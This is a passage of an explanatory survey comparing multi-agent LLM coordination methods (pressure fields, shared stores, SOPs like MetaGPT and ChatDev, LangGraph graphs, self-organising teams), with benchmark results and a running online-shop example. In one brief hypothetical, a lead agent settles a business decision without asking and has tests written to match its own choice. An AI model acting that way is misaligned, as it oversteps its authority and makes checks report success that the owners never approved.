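*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (Rodriguez, 2026) tested stigmergy, or coordination through changes to the work itself, on meeting schedules. Each problem had 20 to 60 meetings, three to five rooms and five days split into 20 two-hour blocks. Software gave each block a "pressure" score that rose with empty slots, double-booked people and uneven room use. Agents proposed changes to high-pressure blocks, and the software tried each change on a copy and kept only those that lowered the pressure.

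Rodriguez compared this pressure field with four other methods. Two were simple controls that took the blocks in a fixed order or at random and applied changes without checking whether they helped. The third was a conversation, in which a coordinator picked a block, and then a proposer and a validator discussed it for up to five turns. The fourth was a hierarchy, in which a fixed rule always picked the block with the highest pressure and one agent proposed a change. All methods used the same very small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) and had 50 rounds to schedule every meeting without a double booking. Rodriguez ran 270 trials of each method.

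| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Tokens per trial |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Pressure field | 86.7% | 43.3% | 15.6% | 617,000 |
| Conversation | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 161,000 |
| Hierarchy | 4.4% | 0% | 0% | 38,000 |
| Fixed order | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 46,000 |
| Random order | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 46,000 |

Overall, the pressure field solved 48.5% of the problems, the conversation 11.1%, the hierarchy 1.5% and each of the simple controls 0.4%. The differences are large, but the conversation and the hierarchy were weak baselines because they worked on one block per round, while the pressure field worked on several at once. This limit isn't inherent in central control, although Rodriguez argues that it is. The lead agents in Claude Code and in Anthropic's research system start several subagents in parallel.

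The hierarchy also had an avoidable fault. If the software rejected a change to the worst block, that block remained the worst, so the rule picked it again. In two thirds of the runs, the hierarchy never made a change. A rule that picked a different block after a rejection might have done much better.

The number of agents made no clear difference either. On easy problems, the pressure field solved 25 of 30 with one agent, 28 with two and 25 with four. Even one agent, with nobody to coordinate with, far outperformed the conversation, so the advantage probably comes from measuring each block and testing many changes, which a lead agent could also do.

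Rodriguez proves that local improvements add up under one condition. Suppose there are $n$ blocks, and changing one of them raises the pressure of any other by at most $\varepsilon$. A change that lowers its own block's pressure by $\delta$ is then certain to improve the whole schedule if

$$\delta > (n-1)\,\varepsilon$$

In the scheduling task $\varepsilon$ is zero, because each block's pressure depends only on that block. In code, $\varepsilon$ is often not zero. When A changes what `price(item)` returns, A's own file may get better while every page that calls the function breaks. Agents that each improve their own part could then make the shop worse.

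### Control over writes and actions

An agent can act on a bad entry in a shared store as easily as on a good one. PatchBoard puts a program between the agents and the store. At the start, an agent called the Architect defines the fields of a shared record and which agents may change them. To report the new price format, A would then propose an edit such as

```json
{"op": "replace", "path": "/functions/price/returns", "value": "pair"}
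```

The program checks that A is allowed to change this field, applies the edit to a temporary copy, and tests whether the result has the right types and obeys any other rules. It commits the edit only if every check succeeds. A can also require that the field still contain "number" for the edit to go through, which works as a version check.

*PatchBoard* reports tests with the model Qwen-plus on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as putting a clean apple on the dining table. PatchBoard succeeded in 84.6% of 630 attempts. A team built with the LangGraph toolkit, in which a supervisor directed a planner, an actor and a critic, succeeded 30.8% of the time. Flock, a blackboard system, succeeded 61.6% of the time. PatchBoard used 45,500 tokens per success, compared with 368,300 for the LangGraph team and 64,200 for Flock.

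PatchBoard also beat a plain blackboard and one with structured entries, so a shared store alone doesn't explain its results. Removing the checked edits, or the limits on how much of the record each agent sees, caused the largest drops in success. The smallest view tested, 1,000 characters, gave the best combination of success and cost. The agents took turns choosing the actions of a single household robot, so the experiment shows that a clean record helps agents working in sequence but doesn't test parallel work.

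Like other format checks, these can't catch false content. PatchBoard accepted 43% of 200 false claims. It did block unauthorised edits. When the researchers tried 200 on each system, the plain blackboard accepted 68%, the structured one 52% and PatchBoard none.

Actions outside the store need a different safeguard. If two agents both look up a customer's order, they waste only some tokens, but if both send the refund, the shop pays twice. In *CoAct* (2026), agents can use read-only tools at any time and write important findings to a shared memory, but they have to decide jointly before any agent takes an action that changes a shared or outside system.

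In tests on mathematics, web research, financial analysis and user assistance, CoAct did better than a single agent, parallel agents that didn't communicate, and a team with unstructured communication. It also used its communication tokens more efficiently than free discussion did. But adding agents or using a stronger model didn't always help. Agreeing before acting also makes agents wait for each other, a delay DeLM was designed to avoid, so it makes sense only where a mistake is hard to undo.

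A shared store can also work alongside a lead agent. In 2025, Salemi and colleagues built a blackboard for finding data. Mao and colleagues describe this kind of system as one in which a control agent decides which request to post and other agents volunteer information in response. In the shop, a lead could post a request for last year's refund figures without knowing which agent has the payment files. The lead still controls what happens next, but the other agents decide who can help.

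### Anthropic's five patterns

In April 2026 Anthropic published guidance for developers choosing among five designs.

| Pattern | How it works | Where Anthropic recommends it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Generator and verifier | One agent produces a result, and another accepts it or returns it with criticism | Quality is critical and the criteria are explicit |
| Orchestrator and subagents | A lead agent assigns short tasks and combines the results | The job divides clearly into bounded parts |
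| Agent team | A coordinator's workers stay alive and take on one task after another | The parts are long and independent |
| Message bus | Agents publish events, and a router delivers them to subscribers | Events determine what happens next |
| Shared state | Agents read and write a common store | Agents build on each other's findings |

Anthropic's example of a message bus is a system for handling security alerts, which nobody can predict. One agent classifies each alert, and the router passes it to an agent that specialises in networks or in stolen passwords. Its example of shared state is a research project in which separate agents read academic papers, industry reports, patents and news. If the agent reading papers finds an important researcher, the agent reading industry reports can look into that researcher's company.

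Information that should start some work belongs on a message bus, while information that can wait until an agent needs it belongs in a shared store. In the shop, a failed invoice test should start an agent, so it goes on the bus. The return type of `price(item)` goes in the store, because an agent that starts next week will need it too. Anthropic advises moving to shared state if agents on a bus mostly publish findings.

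Anthropic also recommends shared state where no single failure should stop the system, because there is no coordinator or router that could fail. Qi and colleagues' experiments partly support this. When every agent had a 20% chance of missing each step, AOrchestra lost more than half of its score because its coordinator missed steps too. A ScaleMAS team with one permanently failing agent did about as well as its healthy members alone. But DeLM, which also has no lead agent, fell below 1% when one agent failed, possibly because the failure disrupted the initial division of the task. The shared store can also fail.

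Anthropic recommends starting with a lead agent and subagents for most uses, saying this handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination overhead. It gives no measurements for this, and Stanford's later results on programming conflict with it. Mao and colleagues expected coordination to help mainly on long tasks, because a single agent often finishes a short one first. But DeLM also did better on SWE-bench Verified, where runs with Gemini 3 Flash averaged only one or two minutes. Two DeLM agents scored 63.7%, compared with 55.3% for AOrchestra at the same cost per task.

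## Standard operating procedures

A lead agent decides during the run which agent does what. With a standard operating procedure (SOP), a developer makes most of those decisions before any agent starts. An SOP for the change to `price(item)` might look like this:

| What the SOP fixes | In the online shop | What it leaves to the agents |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Roles | A changes functions, B writes pages, C tests | How to do each job |
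| Order of steps | A, then B, then C | When a piece of work is good enough to pass on |
| Document formats | A reports the function's name, its return type and a sample result | Whether the report is true |
| Checks between steps | B starts only if the sample matches the return type | Faults that the check doesn't cover |
| Limits on repetition | B gets three attempts at the page | What to change each time |

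These rules settle many questions that agents would otherwise have to resolve by message, though the agents still supply all the content. Agent A doesn't have to work out whom to tell, agent B knows when to start, and no exchange can go on forever.

An SOP also needs something to enforce it. Samway and colleagues told some of their coding teams to plan, implement and verify, but a model can skip a step that exists only in its instructions. The harness can prevent this by starting each agent only after the previous one has submitted its report.

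### MetaGPT's software company

One of the best-known SOPs for agents comes from Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*. It turns a short request, such as "Create a snake game", into a working program. Five agents with the job titles of a software company work in a fixed order:

1. The product manager writes a requirements document with goals, user stories, an analysis of competing products and a list of requirements.
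2. The architect turns this into a list of files, data structures, interface definitions and a diagram of which part calls which.
3. The project manager breaks the design into tasks, one for each code file.
4. The engineer writes the code.
5. The tester, called the QA engineer, writes unit tests, each of which checks one small part of the program.

The second step would have helped the shop most. An architect would have written down what `price(item)` returns before anyone wrote the function or the invoice page, so A and B would have worked from the same definition.

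In MetaGPT, agents publish their documents to a common message pool, and each agent's role determines which ones it receives. The architect works from the requirements document and makes little use of the tester's reports. An agent starts once every document it depends on has arrived. MetaGPT therefore keeps documents in a shared store, delivers them by subscription and uses a workflow to decide the order in which agents work.

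Hong and colleagues preferred documents to conversation because details get distorted as agents retell them, and because agents in role-playing systems tend to make small talk. In their invented example, a product manager says hello and an architect asks about lunch.

The engineer also runs its code against tests. If a test fails, the engineer compares the error with the requirements, the design and its own earlier attempts, then tries again, up to three times.

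Required documents don't guarantee that the parts fit together. In a demonstration in the paper, the architect's file list includes `color_picker.py`, and the engineer writes a class called `ColorPicker` in that file. The tester's code uses the class, but its import line is commented out, next to a note suggesting that someone might move the class to a file of that name. As printed, the test would stop with an error before it checked anything.

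### What the 2023 results measured

MetaGPT, using GPT-4, solved 85.9% of the HumanEval programming tasks. OpenAI reported 67% for GPT-4 alone, but when Hong and colleagues ran GPT-4 themselves, it scored 72% with the plain prompt and 81% once they extracted the code properly from its answers. MetaGPT without the test loop scored about 82%. Running the tests therefore accounts for nearly all of its lead over GPT-4 with proper extraction, and the roles and documents seem to have added little.

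HumanEval may be a poor test of an SOP, because each task asks for a single function and leaves a product manager little to do. Hong and colleagues also wrote 70 requests for whole programs, mostly small games and tools, and used seven of them to compare MetaGPT with ChatDev.

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fixes the order of work but lets agents settle the content by talking. Its three phases (design, coding and testing) are divided into five subtasks. In each subtask, one agent gives instructions and another carries them out. The second agent can first ask for details, such as the exact name of a software library. The conversation ends after ten rounds, or earlier if two revisions in a row leave the code unchanged. Only the solution goes on to the next phase, so later agents don't see the discussion that produced it.

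Each group found that its own system was better.

| Measure | MetaGPT | ChatDev |
| :- | :- | :- |
| **Test by Hong and colleagues** | | |
| How well the program ran, from 1 to 4 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| Corrections by a person | 0.83 | 2.5 |
| Tokens | 31,255 | 19,292 |
| **Test by Qian and colleagues** | | |
| Programs that ran | 41% | 88% |
| Overall quality, from 0 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Tokens | 29,279 | 22,949 |

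The choice of model probably explains part of the reversal. Qian and colleagues ran both systems on GPT-3.5, but MetaGPT depended heavily on GPT-4. On five of its own tasks, MetaGPT's score for running code fell from 3.8 with GPT-4 to 2.8 with GPT-3.5. The measures also differed. In the ChatDev test, a program counts as running if it compiles and starts, even if it does the wrong thing.

Both papers also tested roles by removing them. On two tasks, MetaGPT's engineer working alone scored 1 out of 4, meaning the program didn't work. Adding the product manager, architect and project manager raised the score to 4 and the cost from $0.92 to $1.39. Two tasks are a very small sample, and the engineer's instructions were presumably written for an agent that receives a design.

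When Qian and colleagues kept ChatDev's phases and deleted only the role descriptions from the prompts, quality fell from 0.40 to 0.22, the largest drop from any part they removed. One reason was that the programmer's role included a preference for graphical interfaces, and without it the agent wrote command-line programs. A role description can therefore help because it contains a requirement that the user left out, and a developer could put the same requirement in the task.

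### Waterfall, V-model and agile

MetaGPT's order of work resembles the waterfall process, in which each phase finishes before the next begins. *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation* (Ha, Kien and colleagues, 2025) used MetaGPT to compare waterfall with two other processes that human teams follow, the V-model and agile. The V-model pairs each stage of development with its own stage of testing; acceptance tests, for example, check the requirements. Agile repeats requirements, design, coding and testing in short cycles called sprints. In all three, the developer chose the roles and the order of work before the run, so agile here is also an SOP, but one that allows a return to earlier steps.

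Each process built the same 11 small games and tools with each of four inexpensive models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-Reasoner. That makes 132 runs. The table gives medians.

| Per project | Waterfall | V-model | Agile |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Files | 13 | 19 | 37 |
| Lines of code | 475 | 934 | 578 |
| Time in seconds | 118 | 226 | 450 |
| Tokens | 13,720 | 29,783 | 30,787 |
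| Code smells (signs of code that is hard to maintain) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Manual tests failed | 100% | 90% | 40% |

The token figures are uncertain because the paper's text gives different medians (16,142, 39,630 and 30,408). Waterfall uses the fewest tokens in both sets of figures.

A median of 100% means that at least half of the waterfall programs failed every test a person ran. Agile did much better, and extra tokens alone can't explain this, since the V-model used about as many or more. A plausible reason is that an agile team can still change the design after a test fails, while the waterfall team in this study could not.

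The evidence for this is weak, though. The difference in failed tests was only just significant (p = 0.041), and Ha and colleagues call agile's lead in quality tentative. They also credit agile because AI-written tests found the most bugs in its programs, but this could also mean that those programs had more bugs.

### An SOP written as a graph

LangGraph, a toolkit for building agent workflows, lets a developer write an SOP as a graph. LangChain's *Graph API*, its current documentation, describes three parts. The state is a common record that the steps read and update. The nodes are the steps, which can call a model or run ordinary code. The edges determine which node runs next. Without the four functions that do the work, the shop's SOP might look like this:

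```python
class State(TypedDict):
    interface: str                                # new value replaces old
    page: str
    fault: str                                    # "none", "interface" or "page"
    tries: int                                    # starts at 0; C adds 1 per test
    problems: Annotated[list[str], operator.add]  # new values join the list

def after_tests(state):
    if state["fault"] == "none":
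        return END
    if state["tries"] >= 3:
        return "person"
    if state["fault"] == "interface":
        return "price"
    return "invoice"

graph = StateGraph(State)
graph.add_node("price", change_price)      # agent A
graph.add_node("invoice", write_invoice)   # agent B
graph.add_node("tests", run_tests)         # agent C
graph.add_node("person", ask_person)
graph.add_edge(START, "price")
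graph.add_edge("price", "invoice")
graph.add_edge("invoice", "tests")
graph.add_conditional_edges("tests", after_tests)
graph.add_edge("person", END)
app = graph.compile()
```

Each normal edge always leads to the same node. The conditional edge after the tests calls `after_tests`, which reads the state and picks the next node. A fault in the interface sends the work back to A, and a fault in the page sends it back to B. After three failed tests, a person takes over. This graph uses three of the four patterns LangChain lists for such workflows: a sequence, a branch and a loop. The fourth is running several nodes in parallel.

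Each field of the state has a rule, called a reducer, for combining an old value with a new one. By default, the new value replaces the old. The reducer for `problems` adds each new value to a list instead, so C's second report doesn't erase its first.

LangGraph's runtime passes messages between nodes. A node becomes active when it receives input on an incoming edge. The run advances in rounds called super-steps, and nodes that run in parallel share a super-step. The run ends when every node is inactive and no message is in transit. Even this short program therefore combines a workflow, shared state and messages.

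LangGraph also limits the number of super-steps in a run, but the default is 10,007. If the developer forgot to count `tries`, a page that kept failing would go back and forth between B and C, using two super-steps each time, and LangGraph would raise an error only after about 5,000 attempts.

When a LangGraph node pauses for a person's answer, LangGraph later runs that node again from its first line. For example, if `ask_person` emails the shop's manager and then pauses, it will send the email again when the manager replies, unless the developer has written it to check whether the email was already sent.

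### Predictable cost and checkable handovers

Because an SOP fixes the steps and limits the loops, a developer can estimate its cost in advance. Suppose each attempt at the invoice page passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the SOP allows $k$ attempts. Then

$$\text{average attempts} = \frac{1-(1-p)^k}{p}, \qquad P(\text{all fail}) = (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $k = 3$, a page takes 1.56 attempts on average, and 6.4% of pages go to a person. A shop with 200 pages a day would need someone to handle about 13 of them. In practice the attempts aren't independent. If B has misread the interface, it may well make the same mistake three times, so more pages would reach the person.

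The process study suggests that a fixed order makes resource use more predictable, though this matters little if the program fails its tests. Across all projects and models, waterfall's token use varied by a factor of two, from 10,646 to 20,493, while agile's varied by a factor of four. The slowest waterfall run took 16 minutes, and the slowest agile run took more than two hours.

An SOP is also easier to repeat and inspect. The steps are the same each time, even if the models' answers vary, so a developer can compare A's report from a run that failed with one from a run that worked. Required formats let ordinary code check each handover and reject incomplete ones.

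Strict formats can hurt weak models. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (Prajapati and Mohite, 2026) tested five agents running Qwen2.5-7B, a model small enough to run on a home computer. The agents refined the question, planned, solved, checked and judged in a fixed order. They solved 45% of a sample of GSM8K's school mathematics problems when they passed on their work as JSON, a data format with strict punctuation, and 82% when they used plain text. The model produced broken JSON 30–40% of the time. If each of five documents independently has a 35% chance of being broken, all five are valid only 12% of the time. When the software couldn't read a document, it passed the broken text to the next agent instead of asking for a new one.

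Their other results are less favorable to the procedure itself. One direct call to the model solved 75% of the mathematics problems, but a single call with a different prompt solved 85%, more than the five agents solved with plain text. On HumanEval, the five agents with plain text scored 82%, while one direct call scored 96%.

### Work that nobody planned for

Suppose B discovers that the invoice needs a tax rate that depends on the customer's country. No step in the SOP produces that rate, and A's report has no field for it. B can leave out the tax or invent a rate, and either version could pass C's tests if none of them covers tax.

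The main objection to SOPs is that someone has to know what the job involves before it starts. Hong and colleagues partly accept this in an appendix, noting that a real software company may change its procedure as it works. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 3*, criticises both MetaGPT and ChatDev for having no fallback when the plan fails. MetaGPT stops after three failed retries and ChatDev after ten rounds, and neither passes the problem to anyone who could solve it. He also points out that nothing in MetaGPT would stop two agents from overwriting each other's edits to the same file. He still thinks that documents with defined formats, checked by running the code, coordinate agents better than free conversation does.

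Branches and escalation rules answer much of this objection. The developer only has to foresee that some problem will come up, not that it will involve tax. Adding a "missing information" field and an edge from B to a person would cover tax rates, discontinued items and anything else B notices. *Multi-agent Patterns*, from the documentation of another toolkit, Strands Agents, describes such error edges for its graphs. In the toolkit's simpler workflows, a failed task stops every task that depends on it.

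The reply has two limits. B has to recognise that something is missing, but language models often fill a gap with a plausible guess instead. Whoever receives the problem must also be able to change the plan. A person can do that but may take hours. If an agent does it, the workflow is no longer fixed before the run.

How much this matters depends on how often the job repeats. After the first tax problem, the developer can add a step for tax that benefits every later run, but an SOP for a job that happens once never gets that improvement. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, citing Agentless, a fixed pipeline from 2024 for repairing software, as a sign that well-designed pipelines can beat more complex agents when the structure of the task is clear.

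### Fixed roles and stronger models

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, reran MetaGPT on HumanEval with a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. MetaGPT scored 93.2% and a single agent 90.2%, a far smaller gain than the original MetaGPT paper reported. They conclude that teams lose their advantage as models improve.

But that larger gain was measured against the 67% baseline. Compared with GPT-4 with proper extraction, MetaGPT fixed about a quarter of the tasks that the single model failed in 2023. With Gemini it fixed about 31%, though that was only five tasks because the single model failed fewer. On HumanEval, the team still read about five times as many tokens as the single agent and wrote 3.5 times as many.

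A fixed procedure may not need separate agents. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports tests in which one agent played every role in turn within a single conversation. Across six benchmarks, GPT-4o mini averaged 73% with one direct call, 79% with a workflow of separate agents and 79% when one agent went through the same workflow. The single agent cost an estimated 20% less because it didn't reprocess the shared text for each role. With a second set of workflows, the single agent scored about a point lower than the separate agents and cost 35% less. The tasks were short, and the workflows came from an automatic search. On a long job, one conversation might outgrow the context window, and one agent can't work on two steps at the same time.

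*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compares fixing the order in which agents work with assigning their roles. In one arrangement, 16 agents worked in a fixed order, and each read the finished work of those before it, then chose its own role or sat out. In the other, a coordinator assigned the roles and the rest worked in parallel. The fixed order scored 12–14% higher with each of three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5). The difference may not be due to free choice of roles alone, because agents in the fixed order also saw earlier agents' results, while the parallel agents didn't see each other's. In a pilot with GPT-4.1-mini, agents that all chose their roles at the same time, with no fixed order, scored 0.50, against 0.64 with the coordinator and 0.72 with the fixed order.

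A more direct test compared fixed and self-chosen roles for teams of eight. Free choice raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594 and lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519. Dochkina concludes that only strong models benefit from choosing their own roles. Two models are too few to show that the benefit depends on model strength. The business tasks were also invented, and another model graded the answers. The gain for the stronger model was small, so a developer who fixes the roles for other reasons, such as allowing only one agent to issue refunds, probably loses little performance.

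## Workflows decided during the run

Suppose agent C tests the invoice page with a basket that holds a mug for 20 euros and a poster for 15 dollars. The page adds the two amounts and shows a total of 35. Nobody planned for this, because until now the shop had only sold things in euros.

An SOP can send the problem only to a step that already exists. In the LangGraph version, the work goes back to A or B, depending on how C labels the fault. A or B may then start converting prices with an exchange rate it made up. After the third failed test, a person takes over.

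In a dynamic workflow, a lead agent can read C's report, see that no agent is responsible for conversion, and change the plan.

| Decision | SOP | Dynamic workflow |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Which agents exist | A, B and C | The lead starts a new agent, E |
| Which steps the job needs | Function, page, tests | The lead adds a `convert` function and a test with two currencies |
| Who acts next | A or B, depending on C's label | E, then B, because the page needs E's function |
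| When to stop | The tests pass, or three attempts fail | The lead judges that the invoice is right |

The dynamic workflow gets further without help, but someone at the shop still has to decide whether to use the exchange rate from the day of the order or the day of payment. A lead agent may pick one without asking and have C test for that choice, so the tests pass whether or not the shop would agree. The SOP wastes two more attempts, but it then passes the problem to a person.

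Many systems leave only some of these decisions open.

### A lead agent that keeps a ledger

A lead agent has to know what it has already tried before it can replan sensibly. Its conversation is a poor record, because the plan soon lies buried under reports and error messages. Li, Abdelmoniem and Wang (2026), in *PROGROUTER*, describe a lead agent that keeps a ledger instead, a structured record of the goal, the progress so far and what each worker produced. For the shop it might look like this:

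```
goal     invoice page shows correct totals
done     price() returns (amount, currency); page written
failed   basket with EUR and USD: page showed 35
plan     1. write convert()   2. use it on the page   3. rerun tests
```

After each step, the lead reads the ledger, decides which worker role should act next, and changes the plan if something has failed. A developer still defines the roles in advance, so the lead could give `convert` to a coder but couldn't invent the role of tax adviser.

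A separate program, the router, picks the model that plays each role. It first scores the progress of the job from 0 to 1:

$$g = b + \alpha r + \beta d + \gamma e$$

The base score $b$ depends on whether the work so far is invalid, recoverable, partly successful or complete. The other terms measure the share of requirements met ($r$), whether recent steps made progress ($d$), and how much the latest step changed ($e$). For each available model, the router then predicts the progress $\hat{y}$ that one more step would bring, and values it at

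$$V\,(1-g)\,\hat{y}$$

where $V$ sets how much quality counts against cost. The router subtracts penalties for time and money, which grow as the budget runs out, and picks the model with the highest result.

This formula probably undervalues work at the end of a job. If $V$ is 1 and the job is 40% done, a strong model that would add 0.3 is worth 0.12 more than a cheap one that would add 0.1. At 90%, with one hard fault left, the strong model might add 0.10 and the cheap one 0.02. The strong model's advantage is then only 0.008, because the formula counts the small amount of remaining work twice, in $\hat{y}$ and in $1-g$. As a result, the router may keep giving the hardest fault to the cheapest model.

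According to Li, Abdelmoniem and Wang, ProgRouter lowered costs compared with the main alternatives and kept performance strong on programming, mathematics and question answering. The benchmarks include HumanEval Plus and MATH-500, whose problems are short, so the results provide little evidence about replanning a job that lasts for hours.

### Searching for a workflow before the run

A program can also search for a good workflow in advance. AFlow, a 2024 system, writes each candidate workflow as code. It picks a workflow it has already tried and has a language model change it, for instance by adding a review step. It then scores the new version on sample problems with known answers and repeats the process, using a tree search to balance improving the best workflows with exploring others.

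Once the search ends, the resulting workflow behaves much like an SOP written by a program. It would handle the basket with two currencies only if the sample problems had included one. The shop could run the search again after the failure, but that would help only with later invoices.

Some newer methods choose a workflow for each question instead of one for the whole set. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites one that reached comparable performance at 6–45% of the cost. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways for agents to improve with experience: changing the workflow, storing memories, training on recorded runs and reinforcement learning.

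A workflow search has to save more than it costs. Trying 20 workflows on 100 sample invoices each, at 5 cents a run, costs $100. If the best workflow saves 2 cents per invoice, a shop that processes 200 invoices a day recovers that cost in 25 days. A job that happens only once would not save enough to cover the search.

The winner's score is also probably too high. If a workflow is right 80% of the time, its score on 100 samples has a standard error of 4 points. If 20 workflows were all equally good and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 87% by luck. The shop should therefore test the winner on invoices that the search never used.

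### Agents that recruit others or organise themselves

In MegaAgent, the agents decide how many agents there should be. A boss agent splits the user's request and gives each part to an admin agent. If the part is too big, the admin agent recruits helpers, and a helper that recruits others becomes an admin agent too. Wang and colleagues stress that, unlike MetaGPT, MegaAgent doesn't need a person to write a standard operating procedure (SOP). But the agents write procedures for each other, as in the brief to the minister of health, so the system creates something like an SOP during the run.

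MegaAgent finished a playable board game within 800 seconds, and none of the other systems that Wang and colleagues tried completed it. In a government simulation, it recruited about 590 agents and produced the expected policies within 3,000 seconds, while the other systems coordinated fewer than ten agents and failed. This is good evidence that a system can recruit hundreds of agents, but it doesn't show that the task required that many, since there was no successful smaller team to compare with.

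*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, has no lead agent and gives every agent the same prompt apart from its name. Each agent looks for missing work, announces a claim to it, does the work, checks it and merges it into the common code, then starts again. The agents share a code repository, a chat server with a common channel and direct messages, and a log of short typed notes based on DeLM's. A direct message or a new note reaches an agent when its next call to one of these shared tools returns, while channel messages wait until its turn ends.

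Zhan and colleagues tested Agensh on the five hardest tasks in ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its behaviour. With GPT-5.6 Sol and six hours, the average share of hidden tests passed was:

| Agents | Five tasks | Pandoc (a document converter) only |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | |
| 32 | 26.5% | |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | | 55.1% |

Larger teams also reached a given pass rate sooner. On pandoc, the team of 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests at the half-hour check, when only about 60 of them had started. A team of 32 took an hour to reach 30%, and a team of eight took an hour and a half.

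The team of 1,024 agents passed 4 points more than the team of 128, but it had seven times as much working time, roughly 4,800 hours in total. Its agents started one at a time, every 30 seconds in the first hour and every 3 seconds afterwards, so all of them were running after about an hour and three quarters. The extra working time may be acceptable to someone who needs a converter by tonight, but Zhan and colleagues publish no costs.

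The experiments also did not include a team with a lead agent for comparison. The results show that a thousand agents can work without a lead, but not whether 32 agents would have done better with one.

The run records show agents inventing procedures. On pandoc, two agents agreed that the author of a change would update and test it, then send its identifier to a colleague, who would check and merge it. Other agents adopted this procedure. After some failures, they revised it so that the colleague did the updating and testing too. With 1,024 agents, some specialised in merging, and an author would ask several of them at once and use the first to answer. These are selected examples, and the experiment doesn't measure how much the procedures contributed to the score.

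Large groups need enough separate work for their agents. When Dochkina increased a self-organising group from 64 to 256 agents on simpler business tasks, quality stayed about the same (0.964 and 0.967), and about 45% of the agents chose to do nothing. That was sensible, but it means most of the extra agents weren't needed.

Agents using a stronger model do not always organise themselves better. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), ten agents using OpenAI's o3-mini completed 103 tasks on average, while ten using the more capable o3 completed 34. The o3 agents sent 29 messages per task, compared with 4.4 for the o3-mini agents.

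### Gains and losses by type of task

Kim and colleagues' own experiment appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). It covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks. The single agent and the four team designs had the same tools, task prompts and computing budget:

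- **Independent:** agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without checking them.
- **Centralized:** a lead agent divides the work and combines the results.
- **Decentralized:** agents debate as equals.
- **Hybrid:** a lead agent directs the work, and the others can also message each other.

The table compares the single agent with the centralized team, averaged over the models.

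| Benchmark | Type of task | One agent | Lead and subagents |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software faults | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

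Financial analysis can be divided well among several agents. One can read the news, another the company's filings, and a third can study the effect on its operations. Crafting an item is a job for one agent, which can make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the grid and crafting the wall. The lead agent split this task into research, inventory and crafting jobs, although only the crafting job was necessary.

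Equal agents did slightly better than the single agent on web research (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%). Independent agents did worst on most benchmarks, falling to 17.0% on PlanCraft.

This is a strict test for teams because a team and a single agent get the same budget, about 4,800 reasoning tokens. A team with a lead agent took 27.7 turns on average, which left roughly 170 tokens per turn, while a single agent took 7.2 turns and had roughly 670 per turn. Many real teams use more tokens than a single agent would, so they avoid this limit but cost more.

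Stronger models did better in every design. But Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. In their fitted model, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,z$$

where $z$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit turns negative at $z = 0.17$, which they convert to 45%. This rule matched 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

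The evidence for that exact figure is weak. The 0.040 has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone could put the crossing point anywhere from $z = -0.31$ to $z = 0.66$. The 0.236 was no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues allowed for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. A separate term for the single agent's score remained significant, but it mainly shows that teams do well on the tasks that single agents do well on. With six benchmarks, it's also hard to tell whether teams fail on PlanCraft because one agent already does well there or because its steps must be done in order.

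DeLM is a clear exception to the rule, because two Opus 5.5 agents did better than one, even though one alone already solved far more than 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. A developer could treat the threshold as a reason to test a single agent first.

Other studies also found that weaker models often gain more. In *MECoBench* (2026), where agents act in simulated physical surroundings, adding a second agent helped weak and middling models most, though one family of models got worse. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms companies. Teams scored lower than a single agent in 12 of 13 combinations of model and service, and the average loss across all 13 was 30.5 points. Runs that used up their allowance before finishing accounted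 for 74% of the loss. The telecoms score fell by 81 points with Gemini 3 Flash and by 22 with the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

None of the teams in Kim and colleagues' experiment followed an SOP, so a developer can learn from it when to use a team but not whether to fix the team's steps in advance.

### A manager with a dependency graph

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, fix the procedure and let a manager agent choose the tasks. Their system is called CAID. The manager first studies the code and draws a graph of which parts depend on which. It may assign a part $v$ only when the team has finished and merged everything $v$ depends on. If $E$ is the set of dependencies and $C_t$ the set of merged parts at round $t$, then

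$$\text{Ready}_t(v) \iff u \in C_t \text{ for every } (u,v) \in E$$

In the shop, the invoice page would depend on `price` and `convert`. B could start only after both were in the common code, and would read them there instead of relying on a message.

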